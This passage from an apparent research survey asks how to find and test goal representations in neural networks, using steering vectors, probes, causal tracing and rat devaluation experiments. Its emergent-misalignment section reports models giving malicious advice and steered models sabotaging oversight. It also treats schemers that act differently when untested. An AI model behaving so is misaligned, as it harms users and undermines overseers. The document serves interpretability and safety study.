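The candidate's locality is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67, and its breadth is 3/4 = 0.75. A single unit controlling only the first turn would have a locality of 1 and a breadth of 0.25, while a set of 100 units controlling all four behaviors would have a locality of 0.33 and a breadth of 1. The criterion requires both locality and breadth, but no principle determines how to weigh one against the other.

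The ten units seem to represent the direction of travel rather than the destination, since the robot often drives to the west bay and then looks for the east bay's shelf. Breadth also depends on which behaviors the researchers choose. If they replaced the first two rows with ten kinds of turn, all of which the candidate controlled, the candidate's breadth would rise to 11/12 even though they had learned nothing new. They should choose the behaviors before seeing the results and make them as different from one another as possible.

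Neither score measures whether one can replace the part without disturbing the rest. To test that, one would compare the edited robot with an unedited robot that is actually heading for the west bay. If the edited robot gets there but hits the walls twice as often, the edit has changed more than the goal.

### One direction, many kinds of misbehavior

Some of the best evidence that one internal state can control many behaviors comes from research on emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained a language model on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect in GPT-4o after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user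 needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has its own direction in activation space. They ran GPT-4o on 44 questions before and after the bad training and, out of 2.1 million features, picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They then steered the original model with each of these and kept the 10 that most strongly produced misaligned answers while keeping incoherent ones to 10 percent or less.

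They named the most effective one "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. The change in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. Its activity rose even when only 5 percent of the training data was bad and the model's misalignment score was still zero.

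Wang and colleagues also describe how Soligo and colleagues subtracted a model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers. Steering along the resulting direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made many different misaligned models more aligned. The models resembled a set that Turner and colleagues had built, in which a 14-billion-parameter model could give misaligned answers 40 percent of the time and stay coherent 99 percent of the time.

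In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) compared a persona subspace with random ones. Before any bad training, Nadaf ran the same answers through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. For each subject, such as medicine or code, Nadaf kept 4 directions out of 5,120, and these largely overlapped across subjects.

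Removing the shared subspace from the activations throughout training on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5 percent. Adding the shared subspace to the original model produced up to 45.4 percent misaligned answers, while adding a random direction produced none. But removing the subspace during training also eliminated the bad advice that the model was supposed to learn, so the edit was not selective. When Nadaf removed the subspace after training instead, only 36 percent of the misalignment went away.

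Three attempts to remove the tendency by editing the weights after training failed, although the three edits were closely related. After one of them, Nadaf extracted a direction that lay about 97 percent inside the subspace the edit was supposed to have cleared. This complicates the proposal to define goals by the smallest set of parameters, since a state can be compact in a network's activations without anyone having found a compact set of weights that produces it.

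Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for a few components instead of a direction. They trained three copies of a smaller model on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. In each copy, they picked the 5 of 368 attention heads that contributed most to a misalignment direction and replaced their outputs with those of the original model. They repeated this with ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

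| Training data | No replacement | 5 random heads | 5 selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 33.5 | 22.9 |
| Financial | 50.7 | 55.3 | 12.5 |
| Sports | 41.7 | 42.6 | 11.1 |

Five heads out of 368 give a locality of 0.73. If we assume that restoring the whole model would reduce misalignment to zero, the scores on this measure are 0.32, 0.77 and 0.74. The selected heads beat every random set, and three of the five were the same in all three copies. However, the final test used only nine prompts, and the medical result is much weaker than the others. The three scores come from three models, so they don't measure breadth, which would require scoring different kinds of misbehavior separately.

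Wang and colleagues found that steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, which steering with a satire feature did. Each set of bad training data produced its own pattern of misbehavior, and none of these patterns matched the effect of any single feature. The toxic persona feature therefore controls many kinds of misbehavior, but not all of them.

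### A goal or a trait

Even if it did, it would be a poor candidate for a goal. The robot's scores count behavior that fits a particular destination, whereas the misalignment scores count malicious, illegal or unethical answers whether or not they lead to the same outcome. A model that praises dictators and tells people to rob banks is not obviously trying to bring about any one state of the world. The same sort of character would give all these answers. Steering with the toxic persona feature produces answers in the style of a comically evil character, and several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm. Traits work this way too, since a rude person may be rude to waiters and friends without trying to achieve anything by it.

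The model might still have a goal, which is to harm people. One could test this with a user who follows advice that sounds kind but ignores anything hostile. A model with the goal of harming this user would give harmful advice in a kind tone, while a model with a toxic trait would stay hostile and do no harm. The experiments so far do not include this test, but the cartoonish style that steering produces suggests a trait.

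Other directions with broad effects raise the same problem. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that a single direction in a middle layer can control the sentiment of a model's text or whether it refuses requests. A cheerful tone can affect everything a model writes without being something the model is trying to achieve. So the first criterion must require that the state represent a target, which can't be established by counting the behaviors the state affects.

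But a trait may change which goals a model pursues. A model that takes on a villain's character might adopt the villain's aims too, and the persona feature would then influence several goals without being any of them. There are some signs of this. Models trained on insecure code were more likely than the others to mention a desire for control, though mentioning a desire is not the same as acting on it. Steering with the toxic persona also made GPT-4o more likely to sabotage oversight in scenarios where safety checks interfered with another objective. Such a feature could matter as much for safety as a goal does.

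### When a successful edit misleads

An edit that redirects a network toward a new target does not necessarily show where the network stored the old one. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a successful edit shows where a network stores a fact.

Their main method for locating a fact was causal tracing. In one example, a language model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the next word after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the words "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. Researchers then restore the original activations in a few neighboring layers and measure how much of the probability returns. If most of it returns, those layers presumably carry the fact.

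Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in the language model GPT-J and used an editing method called ROME to overwrite each fact at various layers. They tested whether edits succeeded more often at layers where tracing suggested the fact was stored. In most layers, tracing results and editing success were almost unrelated, and at layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent. Other methods of locating and editing facts gave similar results.

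So it is possible to overwrite a fact at a layer where tracing finds little sign of it. Similarly, a researcher might give a network a new goal by editing a part that had nothing to do with its original one. This would be useful for controlling the network, but the researcher would learn little about the original goal.

Makelov and colleagues suggest how this can happen. The diagonal patch in their toy network worked through h₂, a normally dormant pathway. They show that editing a fact with ROME is roughly equivalent to patching along one direction, so an edit can succeed through such a pathway whether or not the fact was stored there.

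Wu and colleagues regard such cases as discoveries about how networks distribute information, and reject the word "illusion" for them. They also argue that the test for illusions, which removes the part of a direction that cannot affect the output, rules out genuine representations. They apply it to h₃, which carries the signal in the toy network. Raising h₃ by 0.8 while lowering h₂ by 0.4 leaves the output unchanged, so the test removes that part of the h₃ direction. With the cheese in column 3, patching h₃ from column 7 gives an output of 7, but only 3.8 after the removal.

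This point about the toy network is fair, but it depends on whether the remaining direction is rescaled to unit length. Wu and colleagues report that the original code did this, and they expected it to make the drop larger. Instead, rescaling brings the output back to 7. It does the same for the diagonal patch, whose output without rescaling is 4.6. Both directions fail one version of the test and pass the other, because a network with a single output is too simple for the test to tell them apart.

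Wu and colleagues' criticism of the evidence from GPT-2 Small is more damaging. The patches weakened the model's preference for the correct name, but in the blocks in question they changed the answer as intended in at most 4.2 percent of cases. The unpatched model gets 91.6 percent of the sentences right. Wu and colleagues conclude that the search found no relevant structure, illusory or not.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) is closer to Makelov and colleagues' view on the underlying question. Patching the whole state leaves the dormant part unchanged, so the network does not produce the effect by itself. This seems decisive for finding goals. A dormant pathway shows what someone could make the network do, but a state that never varies in normal operation cannot guide the network toward one target instead of another. Researchers can guard against mistaking a dormant pathway for one the network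 uses by also patching the whole component and checking that the edited activations resemble ones that occur in ordinary runs.

### More than one location, more than one explanation

Comparing a candidate with random sets can guard against misleading edits, but how well it does so depends on the edit applied to the random sets. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show this with truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. Following earlier work, they selected the 16 heads where probes best distinguished true answers from false ones. They steered each head by adding the average difference between its activations on true and false answers. This made the model more truthful, and worked far better on the selected heads than on random sets of 16.

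They then trained the edit itself to be as effective as possible. With these better edits, the random heads often did as well as the selected ones, so the selected heads' apparent advantage had come largely from the original edit suiting them. Both sets came close to matching fine-tuning of the whole model. When they edited 24 heads one at a time, 5 worked about as well as full fine-tuning, and probes did not do well on any of those 5.

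Some random comparisons are still useful. A trained edit can bring in information from its own training examples, so it shows where a researcher can control the network's behavior, which may not be where the network itself controls it. Patching gives the researcher less freedom because the new activations come from the network's own runs, which is why the robot's test uses it. But Wang and Veitch's result shows that "editing this head makes the model truthful" doesn't imply "truthfulness is in this head", since the same reasoning would apply to at least four other heads.

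A related problem affects causal abstraction, a method for explaining a network by matching it to a simpler algorithm. Researchers pair each variable in the algorithm, such as "destination", with some part of the network's activations, then check that changing the variable and changing the activations have matching effects. *Whose Effect Is It?* cites a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that this test becomes vacuous if the pairing can be arbitrarily complicated. Overly complex probes have the same weakness.

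Even simple pairings may not be unique. Wu and colleagues point out that one can read the computation x − x + x as copying x in two different ways, and they show that the toy network has this structure. If a network that only copies a number allows two explanations, researchers should not assume that a successful match in a large model is the only one. When looking for a goal, they should therefore report every set of components that passes the test. If several separate sets can each redirect the network, it may still have a goal that can be changed through each set, but it is wrong to say that the goal is located in any one of them.

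## Invariance across contexts

The second criterion requires a goal representation to keep its role when the context changes. If the parcel robot's ten units sent it west only while the warehouse floor was gray, they would not help anyone predict where it would go after the floor was repainted. The target the network pursues, its internal code for that target, and the code's effect on behavior can each stay the same across contexts while another changes.

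### Target, code and effect

Different steering vectors can have much the same effect on a model's behavior. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, made vectors for 36 behaviors from the average difference in activations between answers that showed the behavior and answers that did not. They did this with seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or the answer itself. Vectors made from the same questions but different prompt types had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86 (1 means the vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles). Yet no prompt type produced vectors that clearly steered better than the others.

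A low cosine similarity is weak evidence that two codes differ, because it gives equal weight to every dimension, including those along which the activations hardly vary. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, use a weighted version:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. Suppose there are two uncorrelated dimensions with variances of 100 and 0.01. The directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary similarity of −0.8, as if they were nearly opposite, but a weighted similarity of 0.998. Among probes for truth, the weighted measure explained 98 percent of the variation in how well a probe worked on a new dataset, and the ordinary measure 56 percent. For steering, what matters is which dimensions the later layers respond to, so Braun and colleagues' vectors may have more in common than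 their angles suggest.

Similar codes can also have different effects. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tests vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning acknowledge a cue planted in the question. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different datasets were moderately aligned but had no effect. In Gemma-3 12B, one dataset's vector worked on other datasets even though it was not aligned with their vectors.

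The target can change while the code and its effect stay the same. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, estimated from its choices how much it preferred each task, and trained a probe to predict these preferences from its activations. They call the probe's direction the preference vector. Harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower on it than harmless tasks on the same topics under the default assistant persona, but 1.15 points higher under a prompt that assigned an evil persona. A similar probe trained on a separate model that only encodes text did not show this reversal, so the wording of the conversation probably does not explain the change.

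Gilg and colleagues then added the vector to one task in each pair and subtracted it from the other. Across six personas, moving from the strongest steering against a task to the strongest steering toward it raised the model's chance of choosing that task from about 5 to 95 percent. A researcher who checked only whether the vector still steered choices would miss that the evil persona favored the tasks that the assistant avoided. The vector seems to be a scale on which the model rates its options, rather than a goal. However, transfer was close to zero between Qwen-3.5-122B's default persona and a sadistic one created by further training instead of a prompt.

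A representation can also stay stable across contexts without driving the model's behavior. Opielka and colleagues found that function vectors differ between question formats. They also looked for attention heads whose outputs grouped prompts by concept regardless of format. In all four models they tested, none of the five heads that did this best were among the five that most affected the answers.

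To predict what a network will do across contexts, the target must stay the same. A stable effect is evidence that the same state is still responsible for pursuing that target. A stable code matters mainly to researchers, because it lets them read the goal in a new context without starting again. The uniformity standard for beliefs exists for the same reason.

### Choosing the contexts

Researchers can vary at least six things:

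- Wording: make the same request in different words.
- Layout: turn an open question into multiple choice, or rearrange a maze without making it harder, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* does with grids.
- Task: move from answering questions to writing emails, or from one set of robot tasks to another.
- Persona: tell a language model to play a different character.
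- Length: compare the start of a long task with the end. Gilg and colleagues cite a finding by Lampinen and colleagues that directions for properties such as factuality can change over a conversation to suit the role the model is playing.
- Signs of being tested: remove anything that distinguishes a test from ordinary use, since a schemer might pursue a different target when it thinks nobody is checking.

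A narrow set of contexts makes the test too easy. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained to distinguish lies from honest answers about geography could also do so for science and history. All six combinations of training and test subject gave perfect scores. But every lie used the same prompt template, so, as *Rift* acknowledges, the probe may have learned to recognize the template instead of deception.

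Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much prompt wording affects the direction researchers use to detect a model's awareness of being tested. The usual method computes this direction as the average difference in activations between prompts that announce a test and prompts that resemble ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, combined them into 36 pairs, and put identical tasks inside them. Directions from the same pair but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.3749 for directions from different pairs.

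The wording also determined the conclusion. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between a model's size and its awareness score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the pair. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8 percent of the variance in the scores. The reliability of the comparison between models, on a scale from 0 to 1, would rise to 0.021 with unlimited extra tasks and to 0.541 with unlimited extra wordings. This is a weakness of the method, and the models may still represent being tested. It implies that a test for goals would be much better with 20 wordings of each of 50 tasks than with one wording of each of 1,000 tasks.

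Varying features of the context independently also helps. Tests usually have a distinctive layout, so a probe for "I am being tested" may detect only the layout. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separates the two by rewriting ordinary user requests as benchmark questions and using conversations as stand-ins for casually worded tests. A probe that responds to the rewritten requests as it does to real tests is detecting the layout.

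### The transfer test

To test for invariance, researchers fit a probe or steering vector in context A and apply it in context B without changing its direction, strength or layer. If E(A→B) is its effect in B, the fraction of the original effect that survives is

T = E(A→B) / E(A→A)

A low T may only mean that B is a context where no vector works well. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, instead divide by the effect of a vector fitted in B, and call the result relative steerability:

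R = E(A→B) / E(B→B)

In a hypothetical example, researchers fit a vector that makes the parcel robot more likely to reach the west bay. They fit it in the original warehouse, where the robot enters from the south, and then test it elsewhere. The table shows how much the vector changes the percentage of runs that end at the west bay.

| Context | Effect of the original vector | Effect of a vector fitted in this context | T | R |
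|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original warehouse | +40 | +40 | 1 | 1 |
| Floor repainted | +32 | +40 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Western corridor often blocked | +8 | +10 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Robot enters from the north | −30 | +40 | −0.75 | −0.75 |

In the warehouse with the blocked corridor, T is low but R is high, because no vector could get the robot to the west bay very often. The sign flip in the last row suggests that the vector represents "turn left" rather than "go to the west bay", since turning left takes the robot to the west bay when it enters from the south but to the east bay when it enters from the north. Averaging T over the three new contexts would give 0.08 and hide the sign flip, so researchers should report each context separately. R is also unreliable when its denominator is close to zero, which is why Tan and colleagues left out cases where even the vector fitted in B had little effect.

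For a probe, a convenient measure of effect is the AUC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, so

T = (AUC in B − 0.5) / (AUC in A − 0.5)

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of a Llama model, the AUC was almost perfect on the first kind and close to 0 on the second, so T was about −1. A probe that only detected whether the city and the country belong together would produce the same result. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds. A researcher who had tested only an early layer would have wrongly concluded that the model had no common code for truth.

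Opielka and colleagues tested steering on Llama 3.1 70B with a prompt that mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended in "salty". They then added a vector for antonyms. A function vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from French examples instead raised the probability of the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and one from multiple-choice questions raised that of an opening bracket by 53 points. "Sweet" gained at most about 3 points from either, so R was below 0.1. Vectors from the heads that grouped prompts by concept raised "sweet" by 49 points when they came from English examples, 54 from French and 35 from multiple choice, so R was 1.10 for French and 0.71 for multiple choice. These results are for a single word, but across concepts the function vectors were usually stronger when the formats matched, and the other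 vectors kept more of their effect when the formats differed.

Successful transfer is stronger evidence than failed transfer, because a failure may mean only that the researchers found the wrong direction. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes for correct answers scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on a second dataset, worse than guessing, but a probe trained on that dataset scored 0.99. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements mostly missed lies told to please a user, but a single probe trained on all their datasets did well on each one. After a failed transfer, researchers should therefore fit one direction to several contexts at once and test it on a context they left out. In *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), a direction trained on four subject areas to indicate whether a model agrees with an opinion carried over to a fifth.

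But a direction that works as a probe in every context may not be the one the model uses. When Ying and colleagues steered a smaller model on factual questions, most directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased its preference for correct answers, by 0.05 on average on a logarithmic scale, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. The questions were all factual, which favored the specific directions, but the result is a reason to run the transfer test with steering as well as probes.

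### How well steering vectors transfer

Tan and colleagues ran the first large test in 2024, using 40 multiple-choice datasets and two chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b. They built each steering vector from ordinary prompts, then applied it to prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompts tended to stay easy with the new ones, with rank correlations of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. Rank correlation compares only the order of the datasets, so it could be 1 even if every vector lost half its effect. The vectors transferred somewhat less well when the added instructions changed the model's normal behavior more, which is often when people would want to steer it.

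Their results within a single context were more worrying. In several datasets, steering pushed the model the wrong way on almost half the questions. This was partly because some vectors worked better when the desired answer was labeled "A" rather than "B", or the reverse, even though the researchers had balanced the labels.

Braun and colleagues found the same problem a year later in one of these models. About a third of answers moved the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3 to 50 percent across datasets. Steering was more reliable where the individual activation differences that made up the vector pointed in similar directions. Braun (2026) concludes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that adding one fixed vector is often too simple to capture how a model represents a behavior. A transfer test should therefore report the share of inputs that move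 the wrong way as well as the average effect.

Changing the task can matter more than changing the prompt. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, extracted vectors for 36 writing styles from answers to short questions, then used them to steer two models writing summaries and emails. Many styles were much weaker in these tasks, especially in summaries. In both models, section headers and second-person narration transferred poorly, while a tweet-like style became stronger. The scoring may explain some of the change, since Subbiah and colleagues note that their results also depend on which model judges the text.

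Failure to transfer can also reflect the model's lack of ability. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) applied function vectors for 12 tasks in six models. The vectors worked best on tasks the models could already do without examples, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.87. A vector that fails in a new context may therefore still represent the right target, but in a model that cannot achieve it in that context.

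Experiments on robots come closer to testing for goals, but so far they mostly change how a robot moves rather than what it tries to achieve. *DiMaS* (2026) describes steering a robot-control model so that the robot moves more slowly. The effect carried over to tasks not used to learn the steering. In the hardest test, on a separate collection of tasks, the average speed still fell, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.032, against a threshold of 0.01).

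### Conditional goals and redescription

Suppose the network that can send a mouse to cheese or water sets g by the brightness of the image, so the mouse seeks cheese by day and water by night. Its target changes every evening, so it seems to fail the criterion. But one could say that it has one unchanging goal, "cheese by day and water by night". One could make the same argument for a network that pursues cheese only when the cheese is nearby.

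The redescription seems reasonable here, but unless something limits it, the same method can give any network an invariant goal. If a network pursues one of two targets in each of ten contexts, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of behavior, and a long enough list of conditions will fit any of them. If every such list counts as a goal, the criterion excludes no network.

One limit is to require researchers to name the possible conditions before they see the results. Suppose they allow only rules based on one of five yes-or-no features, such as whether it is light. Each feature can assign the two targets in two ways, and the network might also pursue either target throughout, so at most 12 patterns qualify. A network that chose its target at random in each context would match one of them only about 1.2 percent of the time. The rule must then predict behavior in contexts that weren't used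 to choose it. An eclipse would be a good test, because a mouse that goes by brightness should look for water, while one that goes by the clock should keep looking for cheese.

A second limit is that the network must itself compute the condition and use it. If researchers activate the network's darkness signal at noon, the mouse should go to the water. If they can't find such a signal, or if changing it has no effect, the condition may only be their summary of the results.

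Herrmann and Levinstein face a similar problem with beliefs. If a model stored truth along one line but reversed the direction for some subjects, they would say it encoded truth differently for those subjects, although a theory of how the code varies could make the encoding count as uniform. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a varying code in robot control, where the right steering direction generally depends on the robot's current state. It is fair to call such a code invariant if a rule fitted in some states gives the right direction in new ones, but not if researchers have to fit a new direction in every state.

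These limits still leave some judgment about which conditions are simple. "Light" is a simple condition for people, but a network might respond to some mixture of color and texture that takes a paragraph to describe. The network's own features are a better guide to simplicity than the length of an English description, if researchers can find those features.

### Subgoals that should change

An agent's immediate target should sometimes change while its final goal stays the same. For example, a parcel robot with a low battery may go to a charging station before continuing to the west bay. If researchers fitted a steering vector for the robot's current destination during the detour and tested it afterwards, the vector might well fail, even though the robot was trying to deliver the parcel throughout. They should compare runs at the same stage of the task, and look separately for a state that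 persists during the detour and brings the robot back to the west bay.

The rule "go to the charger if the battery is below 20 percent, and otherwise to the bay" could also describe this robot. This rule and the goal of delivering the parcel predict the same behavior on most days but differ in unusual situations. If the battery is at 15 percent and the bay is one meter away, the rule sends the robot to the charger, while a robot that aims to deliver the parcel should deliver it first. If the battery is low and the charger is broken, the rule still sends the robot there, while a robot that aims to deliver should look for another charger. A robot that goes to the charger in both situations has learned the rule, and anyone who assumed its goal was delivery would mispredict its behavior.

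## Counterfactual sensitivity to the goal's content

Unusual situations can show whether a robot is following a rule or pursuing a goal. The third criterion applies the same reasoning to a state inside the network. If researchers change the state so that it represents a new goal, g′, instead of the old one, g, the network should do what would serve g′.

To meet this criterion, a mouse whose goal has been edited must do what someone who knew only the new goal and the maze would have predicted. A change in behavior is not enough, because any useful network responds to its inputs. A mouse that takes a new path because someone moved the cheese is still after cheese. Ward (2025) writes in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* that language models may also change their behavior for seemingly arbitrary reasons, such as irrelevant features of a prompt. An edit can also break a network. If the mouse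 wanders into dead ends afterwards, it has stopped pursuing cheese without starting to pursue anything else.

### The goal-swap test

To test this, researchers need situations where the two goals lead to different actions. At 15 degrees, a thermostat set to 20 and a thermostat set to 18 both turn on the radiator, and at 25 degrees both turn on the air conditioning. Researchers can tell which target a thermostat has only by testing it at temperatures between 18 and 20.

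For each situation s, let A(s, g) be the set of actions that serve g. Researchers keep the set D of situations in which no action serves both goals. They overwrite the state for g with the state for g′ and record the action a(s) that the edited network takes. The swap rate is

K = (number of situations in D where a(s) is in A(s, g′)) / (number of situations in D)

Some actions will serve g′ by luck. If b is the rate expected by chance, an adjusted score is

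C = (K − b) / (1 − b)

which is 1 if every action serves the new goal and 0 if the network does no better than chance.

Suppose a network guides a mouse through 200 junctions with four exits each, and researchers try to change its goal from cheese to water. The same exit is best for both goals at 80 junctions, and the best exits differ at the other 120. A mouse that chose exits at random would take the best exit for water at about 30 of those 120, so b = 0.25. The table shows what three edits might do.

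| Edit | Toward water | Toward cheese | Other exits | K | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirects the mouse | 90 | 12 | 18 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Breaks the network | 32 | 30 | 58 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Has no effect | 4 | 112 | 4 | 0.03 | −0.29 |

A researcher who counted only how often the mouse still went for the cheese would think the first two edits had similar effects. Keeping all 200 junctions would also have been misleading. If the mouse with the ineffective edit took the shared exit at 76 of the other 80 junctions, it would have headed for the water at 80 of the 200, giving a rate of 0.40 and a score of 0.20 even though its goal never changed.

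Random choice is not always the right baseline. If an edit made the mouse turn right at every junction, and the water was on the right at half of them, K would be 0.5. Researchers can prevent this by placing the water behind each exit equally often. They can also estimate b from random edits of the same size, and run the swap in reverse to see whether a water-seeking mouse starts going for cheese.

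Getting the state for g′ is harder. If the network sometimes pursues water, researchers can copy the state from those runs. But a network that has only ever pursued cheese may have no state for water, so failing the test would be weak evidence that it has no state for cheese. Researchers may still be able to change where such a network heads, as they have with a maze-solving network, but changing the location is different from swapping cheese for water.

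### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists have long run a similar test on animals, but they change what the animal wants without editing its brain. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defend their 1990 argument that an animal's action should be explained by beliefs and desires only with experimental evidence that a belief about the action's outcome and a desire for that outcome combined rationally to produce the action. Hommel (2021), in *GOALIATH*, summarizes this as two criteria. The animal must show that it knows how the action relates to the outcome (the belief criterion) and that it wants the outcome (the desire criterion).

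Some behavior that looks purposeful fails the belief criterion. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that pecked at a small visual signal because food had always followed it. Experimenters then withheld the food whenever the bird pecked. The signal no longer predicted food, so the pecking died out. But once the bird stopped pecking, food followed the signal again, and the pecking came back. The bird went through two such cycles in 40 trials. A bird that understood that pecking prevented the food would not have started again.

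Outcome devaluation tests the desire criterion. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and gave them another kind regardless of whether they pressed. They then made the experimental group averse to the lever's food and the control group averse to the free food. To create the aversion to the lever's food, which was sucrose pellets, they paired eating the pellets with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, over several sessions (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*). When the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer produced anything, the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

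Both groups had acquired an aversion, so a general loss of appetite cannot explain the difference. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. No food arrived during the final test, so the rats could not learn by pressing that the lever led to something unpleasant. They had to combine what they already knew about the lever with their new dislike of the food. The result was the same whether the rats had received the two foods on separate days or alternately within each session.

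Adams later found that long training turned the pressing into a habit. Rats that had earned food with 100 presses pressed less once the food lost its value, but rats that had earned it with 500 presses did not. A system can therefore meet the third criterion early in training and fail it later, even though its everyday behavior looks the same.

Experiments with two foods come closer to a goal swap. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, rats learned one action for grain pellets and another for sucrose pellets. The experimenters let each rat eat one of the foods freely for an hour, then offered both actions for ten minutes without rewarding either. They later repeated the test with the other food. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* reports the usual result from a similar test, in which rats pressed less on the lever whose food they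 had just filled up on, regardless of their earlier drug treatment. *Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons* gives a formula for scoring such tests:

index = (presses for valued food − presses for devalued food) / (all presses)

A rat that presses 30 times for the valued food and 10 times for the other scores 0.5 on the index. If it loses interest in both and presses 5 times for each, it scores 0, so the index distinguishes a change of target from a general decline.

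A negative result is harder to interpret because, as Heyes and Dickinson point out, the behavior may not depend on a desire, or the experimenters may have failed to change the desire. For example, switching rats from hunger to thirst changes how they work for a sugar solution only if they have previously tasted it while thirsty. An experimenter who did not know this could wrongly conclude that the rats had no desire for the solution.

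A change in an outcome's value can also affect some actions and not others. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a row, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. They gave half of the rats an injection that made them ill right after the only session with sugar, and gave the rest the same injection six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In an unrewarded test the next day, the first group performed the final action less often than the second group, but the initial action just as often. In another experiment, tasting the sugar again after the illness reduced the initial action but not the final one. Researchers who edit a network's goal and watch only one behavior could miss an effect, or mistake a partial one for a complete change of goal.

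Devaluation does not show what form the goal takes inside the animal. Hommel warns that observers tend to infer an inner goal from behavior and then use it to explain the same behavior, when the goal may exist mainly in the observers' minds. The two-food test avoids some of this circularity, because a rat that switches levers must carry some information about which lever produces which food. But that information and the rat's desire for the food could each be spread across many parts of the brain.

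### What would happen if actions had different effects

One can also keep the goal fixed and change the effects of actions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it would not adjust if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

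Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one with probability 0.1. The mouse chooses a direction, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

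and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Suppose someone now moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this. An agent would start choosing left. It should also choose left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice changes so that the mouse slips three times out of four. A mouse that had merely learned to head toward the cheese would pass the first test but fail the second, because it would go on choosing right and sliding left.

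By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would keep turning the heater on in a cold room even if someone altered the heater to cool the room. But Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat and its designers together as an agent, since the designers would have built it differently if they had known what the heater would do. They treat networks trained by reinforcement learning the same way. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally cannot adapt because its weights no longer change.

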